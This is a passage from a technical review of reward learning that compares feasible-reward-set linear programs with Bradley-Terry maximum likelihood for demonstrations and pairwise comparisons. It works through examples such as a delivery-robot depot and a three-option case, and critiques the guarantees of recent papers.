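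To test whether a comparison is open, one can use two linear programs to minimize and maximize $-3w_1+4w_2$ over the feasible set. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, the minimum is −1 and the maximum is 1. The opposite signs mean that feasible rewards disagree about the winner. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses this test to choose the next comparison to ask about. Its algorithm generates many pairs of trajectories and measures the uncertainty of each pair by the width of the interval between the minimum and maximum, or sets it to zero if every feasible reward agrees on the pair. It then picks the pair with the greatest uncertainty.

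Shi and Knox choose questions that cut the remaining region roughly in half. The (−3, 4) comparison is nearly ideal because it divides the wedge's 18.4-degree angle into parts of 8.1 and 10.3 degrees. With $n$ features, the number of questions they need grows in proportion to $n$ times the logarithm of a quantity that includes the required precision. Because every question cuts through the remaining region, either answer leaves part of it, and the constraints never conflict. A mistaken answer therefore removes the true weights without causing a later contradiction that would reveal the mistake.

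### Rewards that make a demonstrator optimal

Demonstrations also give inequalities, because an optimal demonstrator implicitly prefers the chosen behaviour to all the alternatives. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

In the simplest version, the reward $R$ depends only on the state. Number the actions so that the demonstrator always takes action $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities under action $a$. The demonstrator's expected return from each state is then $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. Action $a_1$ is optimal everywhere if no other action leads to better states on average, so $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Substituting for $V$ gives

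$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every other action }a.$$

With known dynamics, $R$ is the only unknown, so these are linear inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action. The zero reward satisfies all of them. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as a key issue and used a linear program to look for a more informative reward in the set.

The same reasoning works when the reward depends on actions. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot, where it can wait for a reward of $x$ per step or drive to its destination for a reward of $y$. Once there it stays and receives $z$ per step. With a discount rate of 0.9, waiting forever is worth $10x$ and driving at once is worth $y+9z$. If the demonstrator drives at once, the feasible rewards are those with

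$$y+9z\ge 10x.$$

Driving may be unpleasant ($y=-1$) if the destination is good enough, and the destination may be worse than the depot if the drive is enjoyable enough.

### The primal and dual programs

Writing out every alternative policy becomes impractical in larger problems. Linear programming avoids this by describing the search for an optimal policy in two equivalent ways. In the terminology of Kim and colleagues, the primal program looks for a number $V(s)$ for each state:

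$$\min_V\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\;\text{ for all }s,a.$$

Here $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The constraints keep $V(s)$ at or above the best return achievable from $s$, and the minimization lowers it to that return.

The dual program looks for an occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair, scaled to add up to 1:

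$$\max_{d\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\;\text{ for all }s.$$

Under the constraint, a policy can be in a state only if it started there or transitioned into it. The objective is the policy's average reward per discounted step, which is its return times $1-\gamma$.

Now take any $V$ that satisfies the primal constraints and any $d$ that satisfies the dual ones. Multiply each primal constraint by $d(s,a)$ and add them up. The bookkeeping rule simplifies the result to

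$$\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d(s,a)\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)V(s).$$

So any feasible $V$ gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. The duality gap is the difference between this bound and a policy's return. If the gap is zero for the demonstrator's occupancy measure $d_e$, no policy can have a higher return, so the demonstrator is optimal. Conversely, if the demonstrator is optimal, the optimal value function is a feasible $V$ with zero gap. A reward therefore makes the demonstrator optimal exactly when some $V$ satisfies the primal constraints and has zero duality gap for $d_e$.

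Reward learning reverses the usual problem by holding $d_e$ fixed and treating both $r$ and $V$ as unknown. All the conditions are still linear, so the feasible rewards again form a region with flat sides. In the depot example, a zero gap requires $V(\text{depot})=y+9z$, and the primal constraint for waiting requires $V(\text{depot})\ge x+0.9\,V(\text{depot})$. Combining the two gives $y+9z\ge10x$, the same inequality as before.

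Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, prove this characterization for continuous states and actions and recover Ng and Russell's constraints as a special case. They also relax both conditions, allowing the primal constraints to fail by up to $\varepsilon$ and the gap, measured in total discounted return without the factor $1-\gamma$, to be as large as $\varepsilon$. The rewards that satisfy the relaxed conditions are exactly those under which the demonstrator is within $\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon$ of optimal, which is $21\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.95$.

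One can also write the members of the set down directly. Choose any numbers $V(s)$ and any penalties $A(s,a)\ge 0$ for the actions that the demonstrator never takes, and set

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-A(s,a).$$

$A$ is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes. If $V=5$ at both the depot and the destination, and the penalty for waiting is 0.3, then $x=0.2$ and $y=z=0.5$. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses the version of this formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

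Changing $V$ while keeping $A$ fixed is potential shaping, which earlier made a slightly wrong discount rate so damaging. The feasible set includes all the shaped rewards, so it represents this ambiguity but does not resolve it. The constraints also depend on the discount rate and the dynamics, so if the learner has either wrong, the set may not contain the true reward.

### How much data the set requires

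In practice the learner must estimate the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy from data. Metelli and colleagues measure the resulting error by the Hausdorff distance between the true feasible reward set and the estimated one. This distance is small when every reward in either set is close to some reward in the other.

They study a learner that can try any action in any state and can also ask what the demonstrator would do there. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in the task. To estimate the set to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, any algorithm needs a number of samples of at least the order of

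$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

in the worst case. Sampling all states and actions equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many.

Restricting the set to simpler rewards can make it unstable. Metelli and colleagues give an example with rewards that depend only on the state. The demonstrator's action leads to a state $s_+$ slightly more often than the alternative does, and otherwise to $s_-$. The demonstrator is therefore optimal if $s_+$ has the higher reward. If a tiny estimation error makes the action appear to lead to $s_+$ slightly less often than the alternative, the learner infers that $s_-$ has the higher reward. The true and estimated sets are then at least 1 apart, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1, however small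 the error. With unrestricted rewards, a tiny bonus for the demonstrator's action could explain the choice, so the sets would stay close together.

Asking for demonstrations in arbitrary states is rarely possible. An offline learner has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and the demonstrator may have avoided the states the learner is uncertain about. In 2023, Zhao, Wang and Bai gave an offline method for tasks with a fixed number of steps. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), it needs on the order of $H^4S^2C^*/\epsilon^2$ samples, where $C^*$ measures how poorly the recordings cover the relevant states and actions.

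Their method is pessimistic, meaning it lowers the reward of state-action pairs that rarely appear in the data. The reward can then make the demonstrator nearly optimal even when the data cover only part of the environment, though *Offline Inverse RL* points out that the recorded behaviour must be sufficiently close to the demonstrator's. Other offline work estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports a proof that its subset and superset are the tightest anyone can learn from such data.

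Kim and colleagues object that the penalty in Zhao, Wang and Bai's set is nonlinear, which makes the set non-convex, so the average of two feasible rewards may not be feasible. Standard solvers then can't reliably find the best reward in the set, and adding further constraints becomes difficult. Kim and colleagues intend their framework to handle recorded data while keeping the set convex.

### A linear program for recorded data

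Kim and colleagues start from $N$ trajectories of $H$ steps, all recorded from the demonstrator. Let $N_h(s,a)$ be the number of trajectories in which the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The estimated occupancy measure is

$$\hat d_e(s,a)=\frac{1-\gamma}{N}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h N_h(s,a).$$

Similar discounted counts give the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$. With the type of relaxation that Kim and colleagues use in their experiments, a reward between −1 and 1 belongs to the estimated set if some $V$ satisfies

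$$V(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\quad\text{for every visited pair }(s,a),$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)V(s)+\epsilon_x\max_s|V(s)|-\sum_{s,a}\hat d_e(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;\le\;\epsilon_g.$$

These are the primal constraints and the duality gap again, with estimates in place of the true quantities. One extra variable for the largest $|V(s)|$ keeps the program linear. The paper multiplies each primal constraint by $\hat d_e(s,a)$ and works with the product $u=\hat d_e r$, which gives little weight to constraints that rest on few observations.

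The term with $\epsilon_x$ allows for sampling error in the transitions, which matters more when the values $V$ are large. A lemma gives the required size of $\epsilon_x$. The user chooses $\epsilon_g$, the largest duality gap allowed. A positive $\epsilon_g$ admits rewards under which the demonstrator is slightly worse than optimal, so increasing it enlarges the set. When $\epsilon_g$ is zero, the set always contains the zero reward but may contain little else.

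Comparisons add the inequalities described at the start, one for each of $N_q$ answers:

$$G_r(\tau_n^{\text{rejected}})-G_r(\tau_n^{\text{chosen}})\;\le\;\epsilon_r.$$

The slack $\epsilon_r$ can also be negative, which requires the chosen trajectory to win by a margin. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large slack and reducing it until the set becomes trivial or empty. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents a linear program that is feasible for any set of comparisons and returns both the reward and the optimal slack. When evaluators rate the strength of their preference on a scale up to 1, Kim and colleagues can require the preferred trajectory to lead by a margin proportional to that rating.

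They combine demonstrations and comparisons by intersecting the two sets, which only requires solving one program with both groups of constraints. In the depot example, suppose the learner also knows where waiting leads, so the demonstration gives $y+9z\ge10x$. An evaluator then watches two-step clips and prefers driving and arriving to waiting twice, which gives $y+0.9z\ge1.9x$ with zero slack.

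| Waiting ($x$) | Driving ($y$) | Destination ($z$) | Fits the demonstration | Fits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

The comparison rules out reward functions that make the drive so unpleasant that it takes more than two steps to make up for, and the demonstration rules out those that make the destination worse in the long run than waiting.

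### The guarantee for demonstrations

Theorem 3.3 of the paper states that every reward in the estimated set makes the demonstrator nearly optimal. The comparison is with policies that visit no state-action pair more than $B$ times as often as the demonstrator does, where the user chooses $B$. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, the demonstrator's average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best such policy's, where

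$$\epsilon=\epsilon_g+(1+B)\gamma^H+(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac2N\log\frac1\delta}+B(1-\gamma^H)\sqrt{\frac{2|S||A|}{N}\log\frac2\delta}.$$

The first term is the duality gap that the user allowed. The second comes from cutting the trajectories off after $H$ steps, and the last two are sampling errors. For long trajectories and a suitably small $\epsilon_g$, the total scales as $\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$, so quadrupling the number of trajectories halves it.

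The proof has three parts. First, the demonstrator's estimated return is close to its true return. Second, by the ceiling argument, no covered policy has an estimated return more than $\epsilon_g$ above the demonstrator's. Third, the other policies' estimated returns are also close to their true returns, but the error can be up to $B$ times larger because these policies may spend more time where there is little data.

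The bound's constants are large. Kim and colleagues ran their experiments with 10 states, 2 actions, a discount rate of 0.95, 20-step trajectories, $B=100$ and $\delta=0.1$. With these settings the second term is about 36, but average rewards lie between −1 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 2. The bound is therefore uninformative however many 20-step trajectories are used. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take 135-step trajectories, and reducing the last term to 0.1 would take about 120 million of them.

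The lemma for $\epsilon_x$ contains a similar term and gives a value of at least 70 at these settings. The term $\epsilon_x\max|V|$ then dominates the constraint on the duality gap. The constraint therefore forces $V$ to be almost zero and limits the average size of the reward along the demonstrator's path to roughly $\epsilon_g$, which was at most $0.01/\sqrt N$ when the demonstrations were used alone. Rewards this small can still rank policies correctly, since only their relative sizes affect the ranking. But the demonstrator is nearly optimal in absolute terms under any tiny reward, so an absolute guarantee is little evidence that these rewards rank policies correctly.

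Actions that the demonstrator never takes also cause a problem. The paper sets their reward and visit ratio to zero, so the theorem as printed covers policies that use them, but the proof does not. Suppose the demonstrator at the depot always drives, so the data never show what waiting does. Let driving and the destination both have a reward of −1. With $V=-10$ in both states, this reward belongs to the estimated set if $\epsilon_g$ is at least ten times $\epsilon_x$, and both $\epsilon$ values can go to zero as the data grow. Waiting forever earns 0 per step while the demonstrator earns −1, however many trajectories the learner has seen.

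The theorem can therefore be relied on only for policies that stay within the state-action pairs the demonstrator sometimes visits. This did not limit the experiments, because the demonstrator took the worse action 48% of the time. With a more decisive demonstrator, information about the unvisited pairs has to come from elsewhere. Zhao, Wang and Bai's penalty lowers the reward of unfamiliar actions like waiting. The evaluator's comparison would also help in the combined program. With $y=z=-1$, it requires $1.9x\le-1.9$, so waiting would also have to earn −1, and no policy would do better than the demonstrator's.

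Another gap in the proof is easy to repair. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent, bounded observations is likely to be from its expected value. The inequality applies to a reward fixed in advance, but the learner picks the reward after seeing the data. The error in the demonstrator's estimated return is at most $\sum_{s,a}|\hat d_e(s,a)-d_e(s,a)|$ for every reward between −1 and 1, so a bound on this sum covers all such rewards at once. Dropping the third term of the formula and replacing $B$ by $1+B$ in the last term is enough to correct it, and the rate stays the same.

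### The guarantee for comparisons

Theorem 4.1 concerns new comparisons drawn from the same source as the old ones. If a reward satisfies all $N_q$ constraints, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr\big(G_r(\tau^{\text{rejected}})-G_r(\tau^{\text{chosen}})>\epsilon_r\big)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N_q}\log\frac1\delta}.$$

With 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{\log(20)/2000}\approx0.039$, so at most 3.9% of new answers should violate the constraint. The statement includes a preference curve $\Phi$ for the evaluator, but the proof doesn't use its shape. It only requires the comparisons to be independent draws from one distribution, so the result holds even if $\Phi$ is misspecified.

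That immunity has a cost, because the theorem doesn't relate the learned reward to the true one. With zero or positive slack, the zero reward, which makes every pair tie, passes on new comparisons as easily as on old ones. (The printed theorem has $\ge$ instead of $>$, which makes it false for the zero reward at zero slack, since every tie would count as a violation. The proof needs the strict inequality.)

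With positive slack, the feasible set can include a reward that ranks all trajectories backwards. Suppose true returns never differ by more than 10 and the slack is 0.1. Multiplying the true reward by −0.01 reverses every preference, but no rejected trajectory's return then exceeds the preferred one's by more than 0.1, so the new reward satisfies every constraint.

A negative slack excludes both of these rewards. Kim and colleagues used −0.01 when they tested the method on comparisons alone. The theorem then limits how often the chosen trajectory fails to score at least 0.01 higher than the other, which is a meaningful guarantee about predicting preferences. However, with a negative slack, contradictory answers leave no feasible reward, and a truthful answer about two nearly equal trajectories might also leave none.

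The proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the reward were fixed in advance. This is a serious mistake, because the learner searches for a reward that passes all 1,000 tests and may find one that passes only because it was chosen to fit them. The stated bound of 3.9% would hold for a reward that someone proposed before seeing the data and that then passed all 1,000 tests. An exact calculation would lower that bound to 0.3%.

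Suppose a catalogue holds a million responses, each with its own reward, and a greedy evaluator compares random pairs. A thousand comparisons involve at most 2,000 of the responses. A reward that ranks those 2,000 correctly and all the others backwards satisfies every constraint with zero slack, but it gets every pair of unseen responses wrong, and these make up about 99.6% of new pairs. A solver that filled in the unseen rewards at random would get about half of those pairs wrong. Kim and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee for any reward in the feasible set, which includes both of these rewards.

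A uniform bound would hold for all the rewards in the set at once, so it would remain valid after the learner picks one. It has to depend on how flexible the rewards are. If the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, a standard result from statistical learning theory gives such a bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward that satisfies all the constraints violates at most a share

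$$\frac{2}{N_q}\Big(k\log_2\frac{2eN_q}{k}+\log_2\frac2\delta\Big)$$

of new ones. The number $k$ enters as the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of comparisons for which some choice of weights can produce every possible pattern of violations.

| Number of features | Largest share of violations after 1,000 comparisons, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 20 | 33% |
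| 100 | No guarantee |

The third row corresponds to a separate reward for each of the 20 state-action pairs in the simulated environment. Reaching 3.9% in that case would take about 12,400 comparisons instead of 1,000. In the catalogue, $k$ is a million, so the bound is useless until there are millions of comparisons. Kamoutsi and colleagues provide uniform bounds of this kind for demonstrations, covering all the candidate cost functions at once.

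The margin is still necessary with a uniform bound, because the zero reward passes every test with non-negative slack. With both the bound and the margin, every reward in the set would correctly predict at least a stated share of new answers, without assuming a preference curve. The new questions would still have to be sampled from the same distribution as the old ones, which would stop being true once a chatbot trained on the reward started to produce responses unlike those the evaluators compared.

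## Direct comparisons of maximum likelihood and linear programming

The guarantees for feasible sets and the theory of maximum likelihood rest on different assumptions, so neither shows which method does better on the same answers. Kim and colleagues compare the methods directly in a three-option example solved by hand and in a simulation. In both, the evaluator is greedy and the linear program does better. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the evaluator and the Bradley-Terry model, but in the example a limit on the size of the rewards matters more.

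### An option that wins every comparison and still loses

A greedy evaluator ranks option $a_3$ over $a_2$ and $a_2$ over $a_1$. The learner gives the options separate rewards $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ and fits them by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. It constrains the rewards to sum to zero and to have Euclidean norm at most 1. The norm bound keeps the estimate finite when the evaluator never makes a mistake.

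The example depends on a very uneven set of questions. Suppose the evaluator compares $a_1$ with $a_2$ 990 times, $a_2$ with $a_3$ only 10 times, and $a_1$ with $a_3$ never. The log-likelihood is then

$$990\log\sigma(\theta_2-\theta_1)+10\log\sigma(\theta_3-\theta_2),$$

and under the two conditions it is highest at about $(-0.72,\,0.69,\,0.02)$. The learner therefore picks $a_2$, although $a_3$ won all ten of its comparisons. The fitted model predicts that people prefer $a_3$ to $a_2$ only 34% of the time.

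The norm bound forces a trade-off between the two sets of comparisons. The likelihood of the 990 comparisons increases with the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the widest gap the bound allows leaves $a_3$ in the middle at zero. Raising $a_3$ until it ties with $a_2$ would increase the log-likelihood of the ten comparisons by 3.9, but it would narrow the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and lower the log-likelihood of the 990 by about 39. The same kind of trade-off occurred in an earlier example, where a limit on the length of the weights reversed a ranking.

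Kim and colleagues state the general result in Proposition F.1. For any $\delta>0$, one can choose how often each pair comes up so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, maximum likelihood picks the wrong option and the linear program picks the right one. They claim the same for pessimistic maximum likelihood, a version designed to handle options that seldom appear in the data.

### Why pessimism doesn't help

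Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, introduced the pessimistic version of maximum likelihood for evaluators who do follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that ordinary maximum likelihood can lead to bad choices even with these evaluators. In their four-option example, the option it selects falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average at every sample size above one. The pessimistic version's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

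A simulation tested this with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size. The estimated rewards converged to the true ones, but ordinary maximum likelihood kept leading to poor choices. Both can happen because the measure of convergence gives little weight to options that evaluators rarely compare, and overestimating one such option is enough to make it look best.

The pessimistic version judges each option by the lowest reward it could plausibly have. For a single prompt with a separate reward for each option, this gives

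$$\text{score}(a)=\hat\theta_a-f\sqrt{e_a^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}e_a}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_a$ is the fitted reward, and $e_a$ is a vector with 1 in the position of option $a$ and 0 elsewhere. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$ over the compared pairs, so it measures how well those pairs cover each option. The small number $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible, and $f$ sets how cautious the method is. The table applies the formula to the example with $\lambda=0.1$ and $f=0.6$.

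| Option | Comparisons | Fitted reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 990 | −0.72 | 1.35 | −2.07 |
| $a_2$ | 1,000 | 0.69 | 1.34 | −0.65 |
| $a_3$ | 10 | 0.02 | 1.81 | −1.79 |

The penalty increases the lead of $a_2$ over $a_3$ from 0.67 to 1.14. Kim and colleagues show that $a_3$ never has a smaller penalty than $a_2$ here, so no value of $f$ changes the choice. Pessimism corrects for overestimates of rare options, but in this example the rare option is the best one and the norm bound has already made its estimate too low.

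Their proof leaves out the method's reference option. Zhu and colleagues let the engineer choose a reference and score every other option by its advantage over the reference, minus a penalty for the uncertainty of that advantage. The reference scores zero. If the reference is $a_3$, the fitted advantage of $a_2$ is 0.67. The penalty is larger than this once $f$ exceeds 0.18, and the method then picks $a_3$. But Zhu and colleagues suggest using the option that appears most often in the data as the reference. Here that is $a_2$, so an engineer who followed their advice would still get the wrong answer.

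### What the linear program requires

The program turns the answers into two distinct constraints, however often the evaluator repeats them. With a slack of −0.01 they are

$$\theta_2\ge\theta_1+0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_3\ge\theta_2+0.01.$$

Every reward that satisfies both constraints ranks $a_3$ first. The program would give the same result from a single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$, because it does not depend on how many times each answer occurs.

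The slack has to be strictly negative, because a slack of zero would admit the degenerate reward that makes all three options equal. The last step of the paper's proof allows a slack of zero, so the proof needs this small correction.

Ignoring the counts helps only when the answers are right. With the tired evaluator from earlier, who gets one comparison in 20 wrong, the linear program would almost certainly have no solution, while maximum likelihood would pick $a_3$ given enough answers and a loose enough norm bound.

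### Changing the norm bound

The learner chose the norm bound of 1, and the outcome depends on that choice. The table shows the outcomes for the same 1,000 answers when only the bound changes.

| Norm bound | Reward of $a_1$ | Reward of $a_2$ | Reward of $a_3$ | Predicted share preferring $a_3$ to $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 34% |
| 2 | −1.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 5 | −4.03 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 75% |
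| 10 | −7.69 | 1.46 | 6.22 | 99% |

Doubling the bound to 2 makes the fitted rewards favor the wrong order more strongly, because using the extra range on the 990 comparisons still raises the likelihood most. Once the model predicts those answers almost perfectly, widening their gap adds very little likelihood, and the remaining range goes to $a_3$. The order becomes correct at a bound of about 3.75.

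A short calculation gives this threshold. Suppose $a_2$ and $a_3$ are tied and the rewards use the whole bound $B$. The gap between $a_1$ and the other two is then $g=\sqrt{1.5}\,B$. Now move a small amount $h$ of reward from $a_2$ to $a_3$, which leaves the norm unchanged to first order. Each comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ gains $h$ in log-likelihood, since the gap between them grows by $2h$ and the slope at a tie is one half. Each comparison of $a_1$ with $a_2$ loses $(1-\sigma(g))h$. Gains and losses balance when

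$$\frac{N_{12}}{N_{23}}=\frac{1}{1-\sigma(g)}=1+e^{\sqrt{1.5}\,B},$$

where $N_{12}$ and $N_{23}$ count the comparisons of each pair. If the first pair is more common than this, maximum likelihood picks $a_2$. If it is less common, maximum likelihood picks $a_3$.

The threshold rises quickly with the bound. It is 4.4 to 1 at a bound of 1, about 458 to 1 at a bound of 5, and about 208,000 to 1 at a bound of 10. For any finite imbalance, a large enough bound restores the order.

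Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is stronger when the bound is small. It weakens as $p(1-p)$ falls, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the more likely answer at the largest gap the bound allows. The same quantity weakens Hong and colleagues' guarantee when preferences are strong. In the three-option example, raising the bound from 1 to 3.75 makes the part of the error bound that depends on sample size about 32 times larger.

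A larger bound does not help the pessimistic version if $f$ is set by the paper's formula, because $f$ then grows with the bound. At a bound of 5, ordinary maximum likelihood puts $a_3$ ahead by 1.08. But with 90% confidence and the formula's unspecified constant set to 1, $f$ is about 86, and the extra penalty on $a_3$ is about 67.

Stopping training early can cause the same problem even without an explicit bound. When training starts with all rewards at zero and follows the gradient, the reward of $a_2$ initially rises 98 times as fast as that of $a_3$. The order becomes correct only after the model has learned the common comparison well.

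### Changing the questions

The failure also needs much less imbalance than the paper assumes. Kim and colleagues prove that the order is wrong whenever the first pair is more than $2e^3$ (about 40) times as common as the second, but the exact threshold is 4.4. Their figure is higher because their proof uses a rough upper limit on $\theta_2$ instead of its value at the tie. A collection of 1,000 comparisons could easily contain one pair five times as often as another, for instance when a new model has contributed only a few of the responses.

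More comparisons involving $a_3$ would correct the fit. With 990 comparisons of $a_1$ and $a_2$ and a bound of 1, 225 comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$ are enough. Comparing $a_3$ with $a_1$ also helps, but each comparison helps less than a quarter as much. If the evaluator still compared $a_2$ with $a_3$ only ten times, correcting the fit would take 946 comparisons of $a_3$ with $a_1$.

If all three pairs appear equally often, maximum likelihood returns about $(-0.71,\,0,\,0.71)$, even with a bound of 1 and a greedy evaluator. The pessimistic version then gives all three options the same penalty, so it also picks $a_3$. This agrees with the Borda theorem.

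### Changing the evaluator

Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to the evaluator's greedy answers, which no finite Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce. But the same failure can occur when the evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

If the evaluator's true rewards are −5, 0 and 5, each option beats the next one down 99.3% of the time. With unlimited answers and a norm bound of 1, maximum likelihood puts $a_2$ above $a_3$ once the first pair is 4.5 times as common as the second, almost the same ratio as for the greedy evaluator. The preference curve is correct here, and the only mistake is the bound, which is smaller than the true rewards' norm of 7.1. With a bound of at least 7.1, maximum likelihood recovers the true rewards exactly, whatever the mix of questions.

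A wrong curve can even reduce the problem in this example. With unlimited answers from the tired evaluator, in the same proportion of 99 to 1, maximum likelihood gets the order right at any bound above 2.3, compared with 3.75 for the greedy evaluator. The tired evaluator's mistakes limit the reward gap that maximum likelihood fits to the common comparison, which leaves more room within the bound for $a_3$.

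Proposition F.1 is good evidence against combining a tight norm bound with uneven questions. It is weaker evidence against the logistic curve, because the failure still occurs when the curve is correct and disappears when the bound is loose. A greedy evaluator makes the bound harder to choose, because the size of the true rewards doesn't indicate what the bound should be.

### The simulation with greedy evaluators

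Kim and colleagues also tested both methods on randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions. In every state, the first action had a true reward of 1.0 and the second 0.9. They generated pairs of 20-step trajectories by choosing actions at random, and a greedy evaluator picked the trajectory with the higher return. For each sample size, they repeated the experiment 200 times with new environments.

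Kim and colleagues compared the linear program with pessimistic maximum likelihood. The linear program used a slack of −0.01 and returned an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, while maximum likelihood used $\lambda=0.1$ and a norm bound of 1. They measured error as the total difference between the occupancy measures of the best policy under the true reward and the best policy under the learned reward. This error is 0 when the two policies behave identically and at most 2. They report that the linear program's error fell rapidly as the number of comparisons grew, while the error of maximum likelihood fell more slowly.

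The result shows that the program can learn efficiently from answers without mistakes. A slack of −0.01 is easy to satisfy in this setting because the program can stretch the two rewards from 1.0 and 0.9 to 1 and −1, which makes every gap in return 20 times larger. The stretched reward fails to meet the margin only for pairs whose true returns differ by less than 0.0005.

The reason maximum likelihood did worse is less clear. Kim and colleagues consider the result consistent with their three-option example, but the trajectories here contain both actions about equally often in every state, so they lack the severe imbalance that drives the example. The penalty is another possible cause. Zhu and colleagues recommend shrinking $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/n$, but Kim and colleagues kept it at 0.1 for all sample sizes, so the penalty in the formula for $f$ does not vanish however many answers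 the learner has.

Testing ordinary maximum likelihood on the same answers would help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wrong curve. In Lee and colleagues' robot benchmark, algorithms that fitted a Bradley-Terry reward without this kind of pessimism did fairly well with greedy evaluators.

The error measure also overstates how much return a wrong policy loses. A policy that takes the second action in every state has the maximum error of 2 but still earns 90% of the best possible return. Kim and colleagues chose similar rewards for the two actions to make the problem harder, and this does make it harder for any method that has to tell the actions apart.

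Most importantly, the comparison included no noisy evaluators. This is a large omission because the difference between the actions is small. The returns of two random trajectories typically differ by about 0.17, and at that gap an evaluator following the standard Bradley-Terry model is close to guessing. Averaged over all pairs, it would pick the better trajectory only about 54% of the time. The greedy evaluator picks the better trajectory every time, so the simulation gives the linear program perfect answers.

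### Two fitting methods in one system

In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used both methods in a system that designs reward functions without running the environment. They tested it in simulations of three tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway.

A language model, Gemini 3, first proposes a small set of measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition. The system then invents trajectories by drawing a total for each feature from a plausible range, and asks which of two trajectories is better. The two differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. The system learns a weight for each feature from the answers.

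One version fits the weights by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model, with no limit on their size. The other uses a linear program that keeps each weight between −1 and 1 and requires a margin of 0.0001. Each version also selects its own questions, the first using the pairs on which an ensemble of ten reward models disagrees most and the second using the pairs on which the feasible rewards disagree most.

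Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well the learned reward ranks 500 real trajectories, using a correlation that is 1 when the order matches the true reward's and −1 when it is reversed. They gave the linear program 1,000 error-free answers. They gave maximum likelihood 2,000 answers from a simulated Bradley-Terry evaluator, with the rewards scaled so that the evaluator agreed with the true ranking 90% of the time on average. When the goal on the highway was to maximize average speed, both methods scored 0.90, with a standard error of 0.09 over three runs.

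This tie provides little evidence about misspecification, because each method received answers from the kind of evaluator it assumes. The methods also differed in how many answers they received and how questions were chosen. The tie does suggest that on this task, maximum likelihood needs at most twice as many answers to make up for noise of the kind it assumes, though with a standard error of 0.09, a real difference could go undetected. On the lockdown and insulin tasks, maximum likelihood scored between 0.71 and 0.94 with the same kind of noisy answers.

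The system can also take its answers from a language model that has read a description of the goals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that assuming no noise is a strong alternative to the Bradley-Terry model for these answers, because that model was meant to describe humans. The answers would make a useful test, because nobody designed them to fit either method. But the paper compares the resulting rewards with reward functions that a language model writes directly, not with rewards fitted to the same answers by another method.

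The table shows which combinations of method and evaluator the two papers cover for comparisons.

| Evaluator | Maximum likelihood | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Kim and colleagues, pessimistic version only | Both papers |
| Bradley-Terry | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Neither paper |

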